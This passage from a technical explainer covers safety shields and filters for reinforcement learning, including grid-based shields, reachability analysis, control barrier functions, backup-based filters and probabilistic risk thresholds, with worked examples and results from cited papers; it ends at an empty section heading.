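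The theorem applies only if the agent starts in the safe region and the model includes everything that can happen. If a gust missing from the model carries the cart one cell too far as it brakes from (6, 3), the cart lands in (9, 2), where no action is safe. A faulty sensor could also let it enter such a state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends preparing for such cases with a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or by allowing only the least dangerous action. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, include a default policy in their masking formula for the same purpose. These measures may prevent an accident, but they do not guarantee safety.

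### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of simulated task. In the simplest, a robot trained with Q-learning had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order. One grid measured 9 by 9 cells and contained walls and four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The other measured 15 by 9 cells and had a second robot circling its centre, which the first had to avoid hitting. Computing the shields took 2 seconds for the smaller grid, which had the more complicated rules, and 0.6 seconds for the larger one.

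On the smaller grid, the researchers compared a shielded robot that ranked three actions with two unshielded robots, one of which received a large penalty for unsafe actions. The heavily penalised robot never reached the maximum reward. The other two did, and the shielded robot learned fastest. On the larger grid, only a shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path. Robots that proposed a single action, or that received penalties for corrections, learned a worse path. The ranking may explain part of the faster learning, since it let the robot update its estimates for up to four actions after a single step.

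The second task was to drive a car clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. In each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. It learned by deep Q-learning, using a network that received the car's position and heading and chose between eight directions. The shield used only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

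In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine that rescues divers. The shield required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and prohibited it from surfacing without any divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded agent obeyed both rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one. For the hot-water tank, two learning algorithms, Q-learning and the similar SARSA, both found an optimal policy with and without a shield, but considerably sooner with one.

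These results supported the claim that a shield need not slow learning, and suggested that it often speeds learning up. They were less informative about how shields would work outside a simulation, because the models of the two grid worlds were exact and the *Seaquest* shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the learning agent saw only the screen.

### What later work kept and changed

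The basic mechanism has changed little. Brorholt and colleagues still define a shield as a function that gives a set of allowed actions for each state and changes the policy's choice only when that choice is outside the set. Researchers have mostly changed the learning algorithms and where the safety model comes from.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses masked PPO in its demonstrations. In one, a drone delivers a package while a second drone flies in the same area. The safety model treats the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's, but the shielded agent reached that level in a fraction of the time and never broke the safety rule.

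Shperberg and colleagues use no safety model. Their agent starts with an empty list of forbidden actions and adds each catastrophic action after taking it. Several agents can share a list, so that one agent's mistake protects the others. The guarantee is much weaker than strong safety, because some agent has to make each mistake once. The agent must also be able to tell which action caused a disaster, and it may have taken that action long before. Brorholt and colleagues assume a partial model, in which the designer knows which transitions are possible and the agent estimates their probabilities as it learns.

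Hunt and colleagues built a shield that uses a neural network to locate obstacles in camera-style images instead of relying on a simulator's internal data. They trained the network on artificial scenes made from one picture of each object. A theorem prover checks in advance which actions are safe, using differential equations for the motion. They compared PPO with and without this shield on four simulated tasks and reported medians over at least four runs.

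| Task | Reward without shield | Reward with shield | Unsafe actions without shield | Unsafe actions with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects on a grid | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Following another car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Cleaning up among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The cleaning task is designed to reward unsafe behaviour. When the agent hits an obstacle, new mess appears, and the agent can earn more by cleaning it up. The shield stops the agent from earning reward this way without changing the reward function. However, its safety proof assumes that the neural network locates every relevant object to within a known distance. The experiments are consistent with that assumption in four visually simple environments, but they do not show that it holds for a camera on a real road.

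## Doing the same for robots and other continuous systems

The cart on its track has 40 states, so a computer can check them one by one. A real car has infinitely many, because its position and speed can take any value within a range. It also has infinitely many actions, since a driver can press the brake pedal to any depth. The definition of the safe region still applies, but engineers need different ways to describe the region and to correct an unsafe action.

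Suppose a car is heading for a wall 20 m away and can brake at 5 m/s². At speed v, it needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, so it can avoid the wall if v²/10 ≤ 20. The highest safe speed is √200, or about 14.1 m/s. At any distance d from the wall, the safe speeds are those with v² ≤ 10d, so a single inequality describes the whole safe region.

Few machines have such a simple formula. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, needs about ten variables to describe its position, velocity and orientation, and they all affect one another. The methods below find a substitute for the formula, and differ mainly in how much they compute in advance and how much while the machine is running.

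### Moving to the nearest safe action

With a finite list of actions, a shield can cross out the unsafe ones. With a continuous range, the usual correction is *projection*, which replaces the proposed action π(x) in state x with the closest safe action:

u* = argmin ‖u − π(x)‖², over all safe actions u in state x.

Suppose a robot's action is a pair of numbers, and an action is safe if its numbers add up to at most 2. If the policy proposes (3, 1), the nearest safe action is (2, 0). If the safe actions form a closed convex set (one that includes its boundary and the straight line between any two of its points), there is exactly one nearest safe action, and standard software can usually find it quickly.

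Projection moves every unsafe action the policy proposes to the boundary of the safe set, so many different proposals can lead to the same action. This matters while the policy is still learning. Projection also requires a description of the safe actions in each state, and finding one takes most of the effort.

### Dividing the state space into cells

The most direct extension of the backward algorithm covers the state space with a grid and treats each cell as one state. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as leading from cell C to cell C′ if it can take at least one state in C to a state in C′. The backward algorithm then runs as before from every cell that contains a failure state. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed for the cells also keeps the real system safe at each moment when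 the controller acts. The proof does not cover the time between those moments, when a fast system could pass through a thin obstacle.

A badly chosen grid can make every state look unsafe. Suppose the cells for the car measure 1 m by 1 m/s and the controller acts every 0.1 s, so full braking lowers the speed by 0.5 m/s per step. A car at 3.9 m/s slows to 3.4 m/s, which keeps it in the 3 to 4 m/s range, but it may move one cell closer to the wall. In the next step, the worst case is that the car is doing 3.9 m/s again. In the model, the car can therefore reach the wall without leaving that speed range, however hard it brakes. The same happens in the slowest cells, so the algorithm marks the whole grid as unsafe.

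Finer speed cells, with a separate cell for a stationary car, solve only part of the problem. The car needs ten steps to stop from 5 m/s, and the model allows it to move a full cell closer to the wall in each one. The shield therefore requires about 10 m for a stop that takes 2.5 m.

Brorholt and colleagues change the coordinates instead of refining the grid. For the car, a suitable coordinate is d − v²/10, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. This distance stays constant under full braking, so a braking car never crosses into a worse cell. In their own introductory example, a point circles a disc-shaped obstacle without touching it. On a square grid with cells of side 1, every state counts as unsafe, but a grid in polar coordinates (angle and distance from the centre) separates the circular paths from the obstacle.

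They tested the idea on three simulated systems. They used polar coordinates again for a satellite that had to avoid several obstacles, and energy and velocity for a bouncing ball that the agent had to keep in motion. For a pole balanced on a cart, they had no physical law to base a transformation on, so they ran the algorithm for three steps on a coarse grid and fitted a curve to the result.

| System | Cells, original coordinates | Cells, new coordinates | Time, original coordinates | Time, new coordinates |
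|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The choice of coordinates requires care. When the coordinates were the ball's energy and height, the algorithm marked every cell as unsafe, because they do not distinguish a rising ball from a falling one.

These computing times also depend on sampling, in which the program simulates an action from some of the points in each cell to find out which cells the action can reach. For the ball in the original coordinates, sampling took 19 minutes, while a calculation guaranteed to find every reachable cell took 41 hours. The safety proof assumes that the program finds every transition, so the proof does not cover any that sampling misses.

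The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, whichever transformation is used. With 100 intervals for each of ten variables, a quadrotor's grid would have 10²⁰ cells.

### Computing the worst margin

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns each state a number instead of marking it safe or unsafe. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the boundary of the failure set, with a negative sign inside the set. The value V(x) is the smallest ℓ that the system will reach from x if the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible under the worst-case disturbances. The safe region contains the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

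For a system without disturbances that moves in steps, *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), maxᵤ V(f(x, u)) },

where f(x, u) is the next state after action u. The worst margin is either the current one or the worst margin on the best path onwards, whichever is smaller. A program can start with V = ℓ and apply the equation repeatedly until nothing changes, much as the backward algorithm repeats its rounds.

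In continuous time, the corresponding equation is

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), maxᵤ min_w ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w) } = 0,

where f is now the rate at which the state changes, w is the disturbance and ∇V is the gradient of V. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes. In words, either the system is already at its worst margin, or the best control can just keep V from falling.

For the car, ℓ is the distance d and the solution is V = d − v²/10. At 20 m and 10 m/s, V is 10, meaning the car can stop with 10 m to spare. Full braking keeps V constant. If the car holds its speed instead, V falls by 10 m per second and reaches zero after one second, the last moment when full braking can still stop the car in time.

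Disturbances shrink the safe region. If a slippery road can reduce the braking by up to 1 m/s², the condition becomes v² ≤ 8d and the highest safe speed at 20 m falls from 14.1 to 12.6 m/s. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) treat the disturbance as the opponent in a continuous-time safety game. They apply this to two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, with the second aircraft's movements as the disturbance.

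A designer can also compute V for a limited period, but that rules out failure only during that period. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) therefore uses the converged value function, which no longer changes as the period lengthens.

The simplest filter allows any action while V is positive and switches to the best control when V reaches zero. It interferes very little but abruptly, so a car approaching the wall would drive on normally and then brake as hard as it could. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) consider this behaviour unsuitable for real machines. They compute the complete set of safe actions in each state and project the proposed action onto a part of it. Their three filters balance smoothness, performance and computing time differently.

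A digital filter also needs a margin because it acts only at intervals. If it checks the car every 0.1 s and the car may hold its speed between checks, the speed limit at 20 m is about 13.7 m/s.

The main drawback of reachability is again that software usually solves the equation on a grid. Bansal and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the computation: splitting a system into smaller parts and, for linear dynamics, computing V only at the states of interest. More recent work approximates V with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. According to Oh and colleagues, such approximations have extended the method to walking robots, air traffic control and car racing. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies it to a compressed description of the robot's situation that a network has learned. But a network that overestimates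 V can classify a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable, so these filters are no longer proven safe unless someone can bound the error.

### Limiting the approach to the boundary

A control barrier function restricts how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. It applies to systems whose rate of change is f(x) + g(x)u, so that the action u enters linearly. The designer chooses a function h that is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it, and requires

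∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there, and is often a constant times h. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, but h cannot fall at the boundary itself, so a system that starts inside the set stays there.

Take a point at position x that moves with velocity u towards a wall at 10. With h = 10 − x and a constant α, the condition becomes

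u ≤ α(10 − x).

With α = 0.5 and x = 8, the highest permitted velocity is 1. The filter therefore reduces a velocity of 3 to 1 and leaves a velocity of 0.7 unchanged. If the policy keeps outputting 3, the distance to the wall shrinks from 2 to 0.74 after two seconds and 0.27 after four, but never reaches zero. With α = 2, the limit at x = 8 would be 4, so the filter would not yet reduce a velocity of 3.

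Because the condition is linear in u, finding the nearest permitted action is a *quadratic program*, a small optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The filter solves a new program at each control step. The theory assumes that the filter updates the action continuously, so the steps must be short. With α = 2 and one update per second, the point at x = 8 could move at speed 4 for a second and go through the wall.

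The barrier filter satisfies strong safety but not strong permissiveness. This point can stop instantly, so a policy that moves at 3 until x = 9.9 and then stops is safe, yet the filter slows it down. In exchange, the filter intervenes gradually.

The difficult part is finding a suitable h. For the car, h = d does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the action, which is the acceleration. Control engineers say that this constraint has *relative degree* 2, meaning that they have to differentiate it twice before the action appears. Using h = d − v, which requires that the speed in m/s never exceed the distance in metres, also fails. At 20 m and 20 m/s, the car would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times what its brakes can do, so the quadratic program would have no solution.

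The function h = d − v²/10 does work, because full braking keeps it constant and so always satisfies the condition. At 20 m and 10 m/s with α = 0.5, the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, whereas the reachability filter would not intervene for another second. But this h is the value function V from the reachability calculation, so the designer must already have solved that hard problem to write h down. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) also builds a barrier filter on a reachability value function.

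Several papers address parts of this difficulty for systems with suitable structure:

- Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, work out in which states of a linear system the safety constraints and the actuator limits are compatible.
- Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, start from a convex set in which the controller can keep the system. They build a barrier from the factor by which the set would have to grow or shrink for its edge to pass through the current state. One parameter then sets how early the filter intervenes.
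- Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, study how the guarantee changes when the real dynamics differ from the model.

Even with a valid barrier, a filter can leave a machine stuck somewhere other than its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses this problem.

### Keeping a verified fallback plan

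A filter can avoid computing the safe region if it always has a plan for reaching a place where the machine can remain safe. For the car, the plan is to brake to a standstill. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare several filters of this kind. One of them, model predictive shielding, does the following at every control step:

1. Simulate the learned policy for one step.
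2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback controller for a fixed time.
3. If the whole path avoids the failure set and ends in a set where the fallback can keep the system forever, use the learned policy for this step.
4. Otherwise, use the fallback controller.

Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall at 13 m/s and the learned policy outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s² for 0.1 s. The car would then be 18.7 m from the wall at 13.3 m/s and would need 17.7 m to stop, so the filter accepts the action. At the next step, the policy outputs the same acceleration. This would put the car 17.3 m from the wall at 13.6 m/s, where it would need 18.5 m to stop, so the filter rejects the action and starts braking. The car stops about 1 m from the wall because the filter had already checked, at the previous step, that braking from this state would work.

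The proof generalises this example. If the system starts with a verified plan, at every step the filter either finds a new one or follows the old one. The guarantee requires an accurate simulation and a final set that is safe, but not a description of the safe region. A related type, the model predictive safety filter, searches for a suitable plan at every step instead of relying on a fixed fallback controller. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) cites a filter of this type that learns a probabilistic model from data and avoids the heavy computation that reachability methods require in advance.

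A weak fallback makes the filter cautious. If the fallback brakes the car at only 2.5 m/s², the filter rejects speeds above 10 m/s at 20 m, although the car could stop from 14.1 m/s. The filter may also reject a policy that would be safe, because step 3 checks only whether the fallback would succeed after one step, not what the policy would do later.

A filter called gatekeeper reduces this second kind of caution. It checks many possible switching times and accepts the policy if, for at least one of them, the path up to the switch is safe and the fallback would work afterward. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the learned policy in every state where model predictive shielding does, if both use the same fallback and gatekeeper's search includes a switch after one step.

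A simulated hallway illustrates the difference between model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes through at 3 m/s. The robot can move at only 1.5 m/s, but it can hide in a pocket at the side. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, waited for the obstacle to pass and then reached the goal. Gatekeeper left the proposed control unchanged on 87.5% of steps, compared with 55.3% for model predictive shielding. Checking the switching times took 10.9 ms on average when done one after another and 1.3 ms when done in parallel. The comparison averages only five trials in a layout that suits gatekeeper, so it does not show how often the difference would matter elsewhere.

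### The learned safety layer of 2018

All these filters need a model of the dynamics. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tried to learn the necessary part of the model from data. They considered quantities that must stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. If c(s) is the current value of such a quantity and a is the action, their model predicts the next value as

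c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a,

where a neural network computes the vector g(s) from the state. To train it, they recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. An episode ended early if it broke a constraint, so in these simulations even collecting the data involved some violations.

Because the model is linear in the action, projection has a simple solution when at most one constraint is active. With limit C, the corrected action is

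a* = a − λ g(s), where λ = max{ 0, (c(s) + g(s) · a − C) / (g(s) · g(s)) }.

Suppose the current value is 8, the limit is 10, g is (1, 1) and the policy proposes (3, 1). The model predicts 12, which is 2 above the limit. Then λ = 2/2 = 1, and the corrected action (2, 0) lowers the prediction to 10. The researchers called this calculation a *safety layer* because it is added to the end of a policy network, and they implemented it in three lines of code.

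They tested it on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, where the agent had to stay away from walls. Agents with the safety layer broke no constraints during reinforcement learning in any of the ten runs per task. Agents that instead received a penalty near the walls kept breaking the constraints with all six penalty zones tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

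These results do not prove that the layer is safe. The learned model's error has no guaranteed bound in states that the random episodes did not cover, and Dalal and colleagues found that fitting the data more accurately did not necessarily make the layer safer. The layer also checks only one step ahead, so it can miss states like the cart's (7, 3), where nothing has gone wrong yet but braking no longer helps. To deal with inertia, the researchers made the layer intervene at some distance from the walls, which was enough for these slow simulated objects. Proving safety would require deriving that distance from the dynamics.

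### Building safety into the policy

A designer can also restrict the policy while building it, so that it needs no separate correction when it runs. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) do this in *POLICEd RL* for a deterministic system with unknown equations. They place a buffer in front of the forbidden area and force the policy network to be *affine* there, so its output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. Throughout the buffer, the policy must push the system away from the forbidden area or at least keep it from getting closer.

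The affine form makes this condition easy to check. Suppose the wall is at 10, the buffer runs from 9 to 10, and the policy's velocity is −0.1 at one end and −0.3 at the other. The velocity everywhere else in the buffer lies between these two values, so it is negative throughout. In higher dimensions, checking the corners of the buffer is enough if the dynamics are also affine.

If the dynamics are only approximately affine, the designer needs a bound ε on how far they deviate from an affine model. Suppose the system moves away from the forbidden area at a rate of at least 2ε at every corner of the buffer. The affine approximation moves away at a rate of at least ε at the corners, and therefore everywhere in the buffer. The real system differs from the approximation by at most ε, so it never moves closer to the forbidden area while in the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues estimate the deviation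 numerically from a simulator, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

At runtime the method takes no more computation than an ordinary neural network, but its guarantee is narrower than a filter's. It applies only once training has produced a network that meets the conditions, so it does not protect the robot during training. The robot also can't use most of the buffer for its task. In the example, a robot starting below 9 could never reach a target at 9.5. The method covers constraints of relative degree 1, such as a position limit for a robot whose action sets its velocity. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024) extends it to robots with inertia.

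*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, April 2026) proposes letting the agent choose only among controllers that have already been certified. A set is *forward invariant* under a controller if the system, once inside the set, never leaves it. In the paper, the agent flies a simulated quadrotor to a hovering position. Each action selects the controller's gains, which determine how strongly it responds to errors in quantities such as position and speed. If every choice keeps the quadrotor in the same safe set, the agent can explore freely.

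The researchers compared the trained agent with agents that chose some or all of their gains at random, running 40 simulated flights for each. All of these flights were safe, even when every gain was chosen at random. Learning did improve performance. The trained agent had an average total reward of −1,873 and changed gains about 27 times per flight, compared with −2,353 and 987 changes for the fully random agent.

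The proof is weaker than the description suggests because it covers each fixed choice of gains but not switching between them. For each choice, it constructs an energy-like function, called a Lyapunov function, that falls whenever the error is large. The forward invariant set contains the states where this function is below some level. Different gains have different functions, so their sets have different shapes. When the agent changes gains, the quadrotor may be inside the old set but outside the new one, and switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. In the experiments, each choice of gains was held for a minimum time, which may help, but the proof does not derive how long that time must be. A single Lyapunov function shared by all the gains would extend the proof to switching. Without one, the evidence that switching is safe is 40 flights per policy, and zero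 failures in 40 flights are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

### Enlarging a small certified set

Certifying one small set is much easier than finding the whole safe region. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, June 2026) combines a small certified set with a learned fallback controller and a barrier filter.

Their method, PS2-RL, starts with a *base set* around a state in which the machine can remain, such as level flight for a quadrotor. Near that state the dynamics are almost linear, so standard control theory provides a simple controller and a proof that it keeps the machine in the base set. The fallback controller uses this simple controller inside the base set. Outside it, the fallback controller uses a learned policy to bring the machine back safely.

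The enlarged set contains every state from which the fallback reaches the base set within T seconds without failing on the way. Suppose the car's fallback is full braking and its base set contains the states where it is stopped in front of the wall. The enlarged set then contains the states with v ≤ 5T and v² ≤ 10d. At 20 m from the wall, it includes speeds up to 5 m/s with T = 1 s and every safe speed with T = 3 s.

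Let φ_t(x) be the state after the fallback has run for t seconds from x. Let h_S be the margin to the failure set and h_B the margin by which a state lies inside the base set. The enlarged set then has the barrier function

h_T(x) = min{ smallest h_S(φ_t(x)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, h_B(φ_T(x)) }.

At each control step, the filter simulates the fallback and calculates how a change in the current action would affect the margins along the simulated path. It then solves a quadratic program to find the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition at each point of the path. The program always has a solution because the fallback's own action satisfies all the conditions. Earlier researchers had developed this type of filter, called a *backup control barrier function*, with fallback controllers designed by hand.

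The learned part of the fallback needs no certificate. If it performs badly from some state in simulation, that state is not in the enlarged set. Poor training therefore shrinks the set without invalidating the guarantee.

Training has two phases. In the first, the fallback policy receives a reward of βᴺ if it reaches the base set safely after N steps and 0 if it fails, where β is slightly less than 1. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.90 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.37 for arriving after 100, so the policy learns to return quickly. In the second phase, the fallback policy stays fixed and the task policy learns with the filter as its last layer.

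Yun and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a vehicle had to follow a winding path that partly left its permitted lane. The measured size of the recoverable region rose from 0.23 with a hand-designed fallback to 0.33 with the learned one. In a separate test with a larger T, the enlarged set covered 98.2% of the largest possible safe region on the cross-section they examined, according to a reachability calculation. That calculation was feasible because the vehicle has only three state variables.

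The second simulation used a quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m but stay below a ceiling at 3 m, so no safe policy could follow the path exactly. The table shows results from ten training runs per method, with 1,000 test flights per run. The position error is the average across runs, excluding the highest and lowest quarters.

| Method | Safe flights | Position error |
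|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Cost limit, Lagrangian method | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Cost limit, constrained policy optimisation | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, fallback designed by hand | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 100% | 0.59 m |

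The learned fallback led to less than half the error of the hand-designed one because it could recover from 69.3% of states near the ceiling, compared with 35.5%. No flight was safe when the researchers removed the filter after training. Adding the filter only after training kept every flight safe but made tracking 41–45% worse.

On one graphics processor, the quadrotor's fallback took 40 minutes to train and the task policy took 12.75 hours. Each decision then took 0.62 ms. The computation needed to simulate the fallback and its sensitivities grows at most cubically with the number of state variables, whereas the computation needed for a grid grows exponentially. Adding two side walls raised the number of inequalities in the quadratic program from 110 to 312, but increased the time per decision by only about a third.

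The guarantee holds if the machine starts in the enlarged set and the model of its dynamics is exact and deterministic. The theorem also assumes the filter enforces the barrier conditions along the entire simulated path. In practice the filter checks a finite number of points, so safety between them depends on the dynamics being smooth enough and the controller fast enough. Yun and colleagues did not test the filter on hardware, and they leave uncertain dynamics and constraints based on camera images to future work.

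## Allowing a limited risk of failure

Suppose again that a gust can push the cart one cell towards the cliff even when it is standing still, and that there is a 1% chance of a gust on each step. No state is certain to be safe, but some are far less dangerous than others. If the cart stays parked for 20 steps, its chance of going over the cliff is about 18% from cell 9, where one gust is enough. The chance is 1.7% from cell 8, where it takes two gusts, and 0.1% from cell 7, where it takes three. A designer who accepts a 5% risk over those 20 steps can let the cart park in cell 8 but not in cell 9.

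### Comparing each action with a threshold

Let ρₙ(s) be the smallest probability of entering the failure set F within n steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 for every state in F. For the other states, ρ₀(s) = 0 and

ρₙ(s) = minₐ ρₙ(s, a), where ρₙ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρₙ₋₁(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The number ρₙ(s, a) is the risk of taking action a now and the safest actions afterwards. For a cart parked in cell 9, the recursion gives ρ₁ = 0.01 and ρ₂ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. For a cart parked in cell 8, it gives ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₂ = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Twenty rounds of the recursion produce the percentages above. The running time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps.

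The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows an action if its risk, ρₙ(s, a), is at most the threshold ε. With n = 20 and ε = 0.05, a cart parked in cell 7 may drive into cell 8 because the risk of that move is 1.7%, but a cart parked in cell 8 may not drive into cell 9 because the risk is above 5%.

The calculation needs a time limit because, as with the cart parked in cell 0, even a very unlikely failure eventually becomes certain. The article suggests setting the limit to the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time that a safety procedure takes. For the drone in the windy city, the article used a limit of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. With either positive threshold, the drone also learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield.

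A fixed threshold can leave the agent with no permitted action. For example, if a gust pushes the cart into cell 9 early on, every action has a risk well above 5%. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) therefore sets the threshold relative to the smallest risk available in the current state, so that at least one action always remains. Heck and colleagues describe a multiplicative version, which blocks an action if its risk is more than a given multiple of the minimum, and an additive version, which blocks an action if its risk exceeds the minimum by more than a given amount. When the minimum is zero, the multiplicative version blocks every action with a positive risk, however small.

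A short look-ahead can also be dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield that checks only n steps ahead may miss a more distant danger and let the agent reach a state where every action is likely to lead to a violation. They recommend looking further ahead than the agent's next decision.

### Taking an acceptable risk again and again

Even when a shield checks every action against a risk threshold, the risk over a whole run can exceed that threshold. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through states A, B and C in turn. In A and in B, it can take a cautious action, which is harmless, or a risky one, which leads to failure with probability 0.1. In C, every action leads to failure with probability 0.1. The lowest possible risk for the run is therefore 0.1, and the threshold is set at 0.2.

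In A, the shield allows the risky action, because an agent that is cautious afterwards fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In B, the same calculation gives 0.19, so the shield allows the risky action there too. But an agent that takes both risks fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

The shield calculates risk from the current state onwards, which leaves out the risks the agent has already survived. The total risk over a run can therefore exceed the shield's threshold, and the excess can be much larger on longer runs. Suppose an agent can take an action with a 5% risk of failure on each of 20 steps and is otherwise safe. A shield with a 5% threshold allows the action every time, and an agent that always takes it fails with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A relative threshold has the same weakness.

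*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges and accepts this, on the grounds that shields which take past risks into account tend to be cautious and hard to compute, and that they block actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. This is reasonable if the designer wants to limit the risk of each decision. But if the designer wants at most 5% of all runs to end in failure, that 5% has to include the runs that failed at an earlier risk.

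One remedy is to divide the threshold among the steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own limit, with the limits adding up to no more than ε. In an episode of T steps, each limit can be ε/T. The shield allows the learned policy's action only if the risk of taking it and following a fallback policy from then on is below that step's limit. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action.

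To see why this works, suppose the fallback policy could have kept the agent safe from the start. Every failure then follows from an action the shield allowed, either immediately or during the fallback policy's attempt at recovery. The probability of such a failure is at most ε/T for each step, so the total over all T steps is at most ε.

The resulting shield is strict. If the total risk allowed over 20 steps is 5%, each step has a limit of 0.25%. A cart parked in cell 7 may not drive into cell 8 until only seven steps remain, even if it has taken no other risk and the move would use only 1.7 percentage points of the 5%.

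Another approach is to check longer stretches of behaviour. Probabilistic logic shields multiply the probability of each action by the chance that the action is safe and then rescale, but they usually consider only the next step or a few steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light and cannot stop when the light turns red. Its method applies the same formula to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, using a neural network trained to estimate each manoeuvre's chance of finishing safely. On a large simulated city map, this reduced violations during training by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that chose among the same manoeuvres. But the method sets no limit on the total risk, so an agent can still take one moderately risky manoeuvre after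 another.

### Why no shield can have both properties

With a risk threshold ε, a policy is safe if it enters F with probability at most ε. The definitions of strong safety and strong permissiveness otherwise stay the same. A shield can have both properties when ε = 0, but Heck and colleagues prove that for every ε strictly between 0 and 1, some environment has no shield with both.

Their example has two branches, which can be pictured as two tracks for the cart. A railway switch that the agent cannot influence sends the cart left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either track, the agent can stop or drive over the cliff. The threshold is 0.5.

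| On the left track | On the right track | Failure probability | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 0 | Yes |
| Drive on | Stop | 0.5 | Yes |
| Stop | Drive on | 0.5 | Yes |
| Drive on | Drive on | 1 | No |

A strongly permissive shield must not change the policy that drives on only when the cart is on the left track, so it has to allow driving on there. By the same argument, it has to allow driving on when the cart is on the right track. If a policy drives on everywhere, the shield receives the same history and proposal on each track as before, so it again allows the cart to drive on. The cart then falls with probability 1, so the shield is not strongly safe.

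More memory would not help. Whether it is safe to keep driving on the left track depends on what the policy would have done on the right track, and the history of a single run does not contain that information. The problem disappears when the threshold is zero, because driving over the cliff on either track then makes a policy unsafe.

Adding a random event before the switch extends the result to other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.1, the cart could fall immediately with probability 0.05, escape all danger with probability 0.85 and reach the switch with probability 0.1. If it falls with probability x after reaching the switch, its total risk is 0.05 + 0.1x. This is at most 0.1 exactly when x is at most 0.5, so the argument above applies unchanged.

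### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

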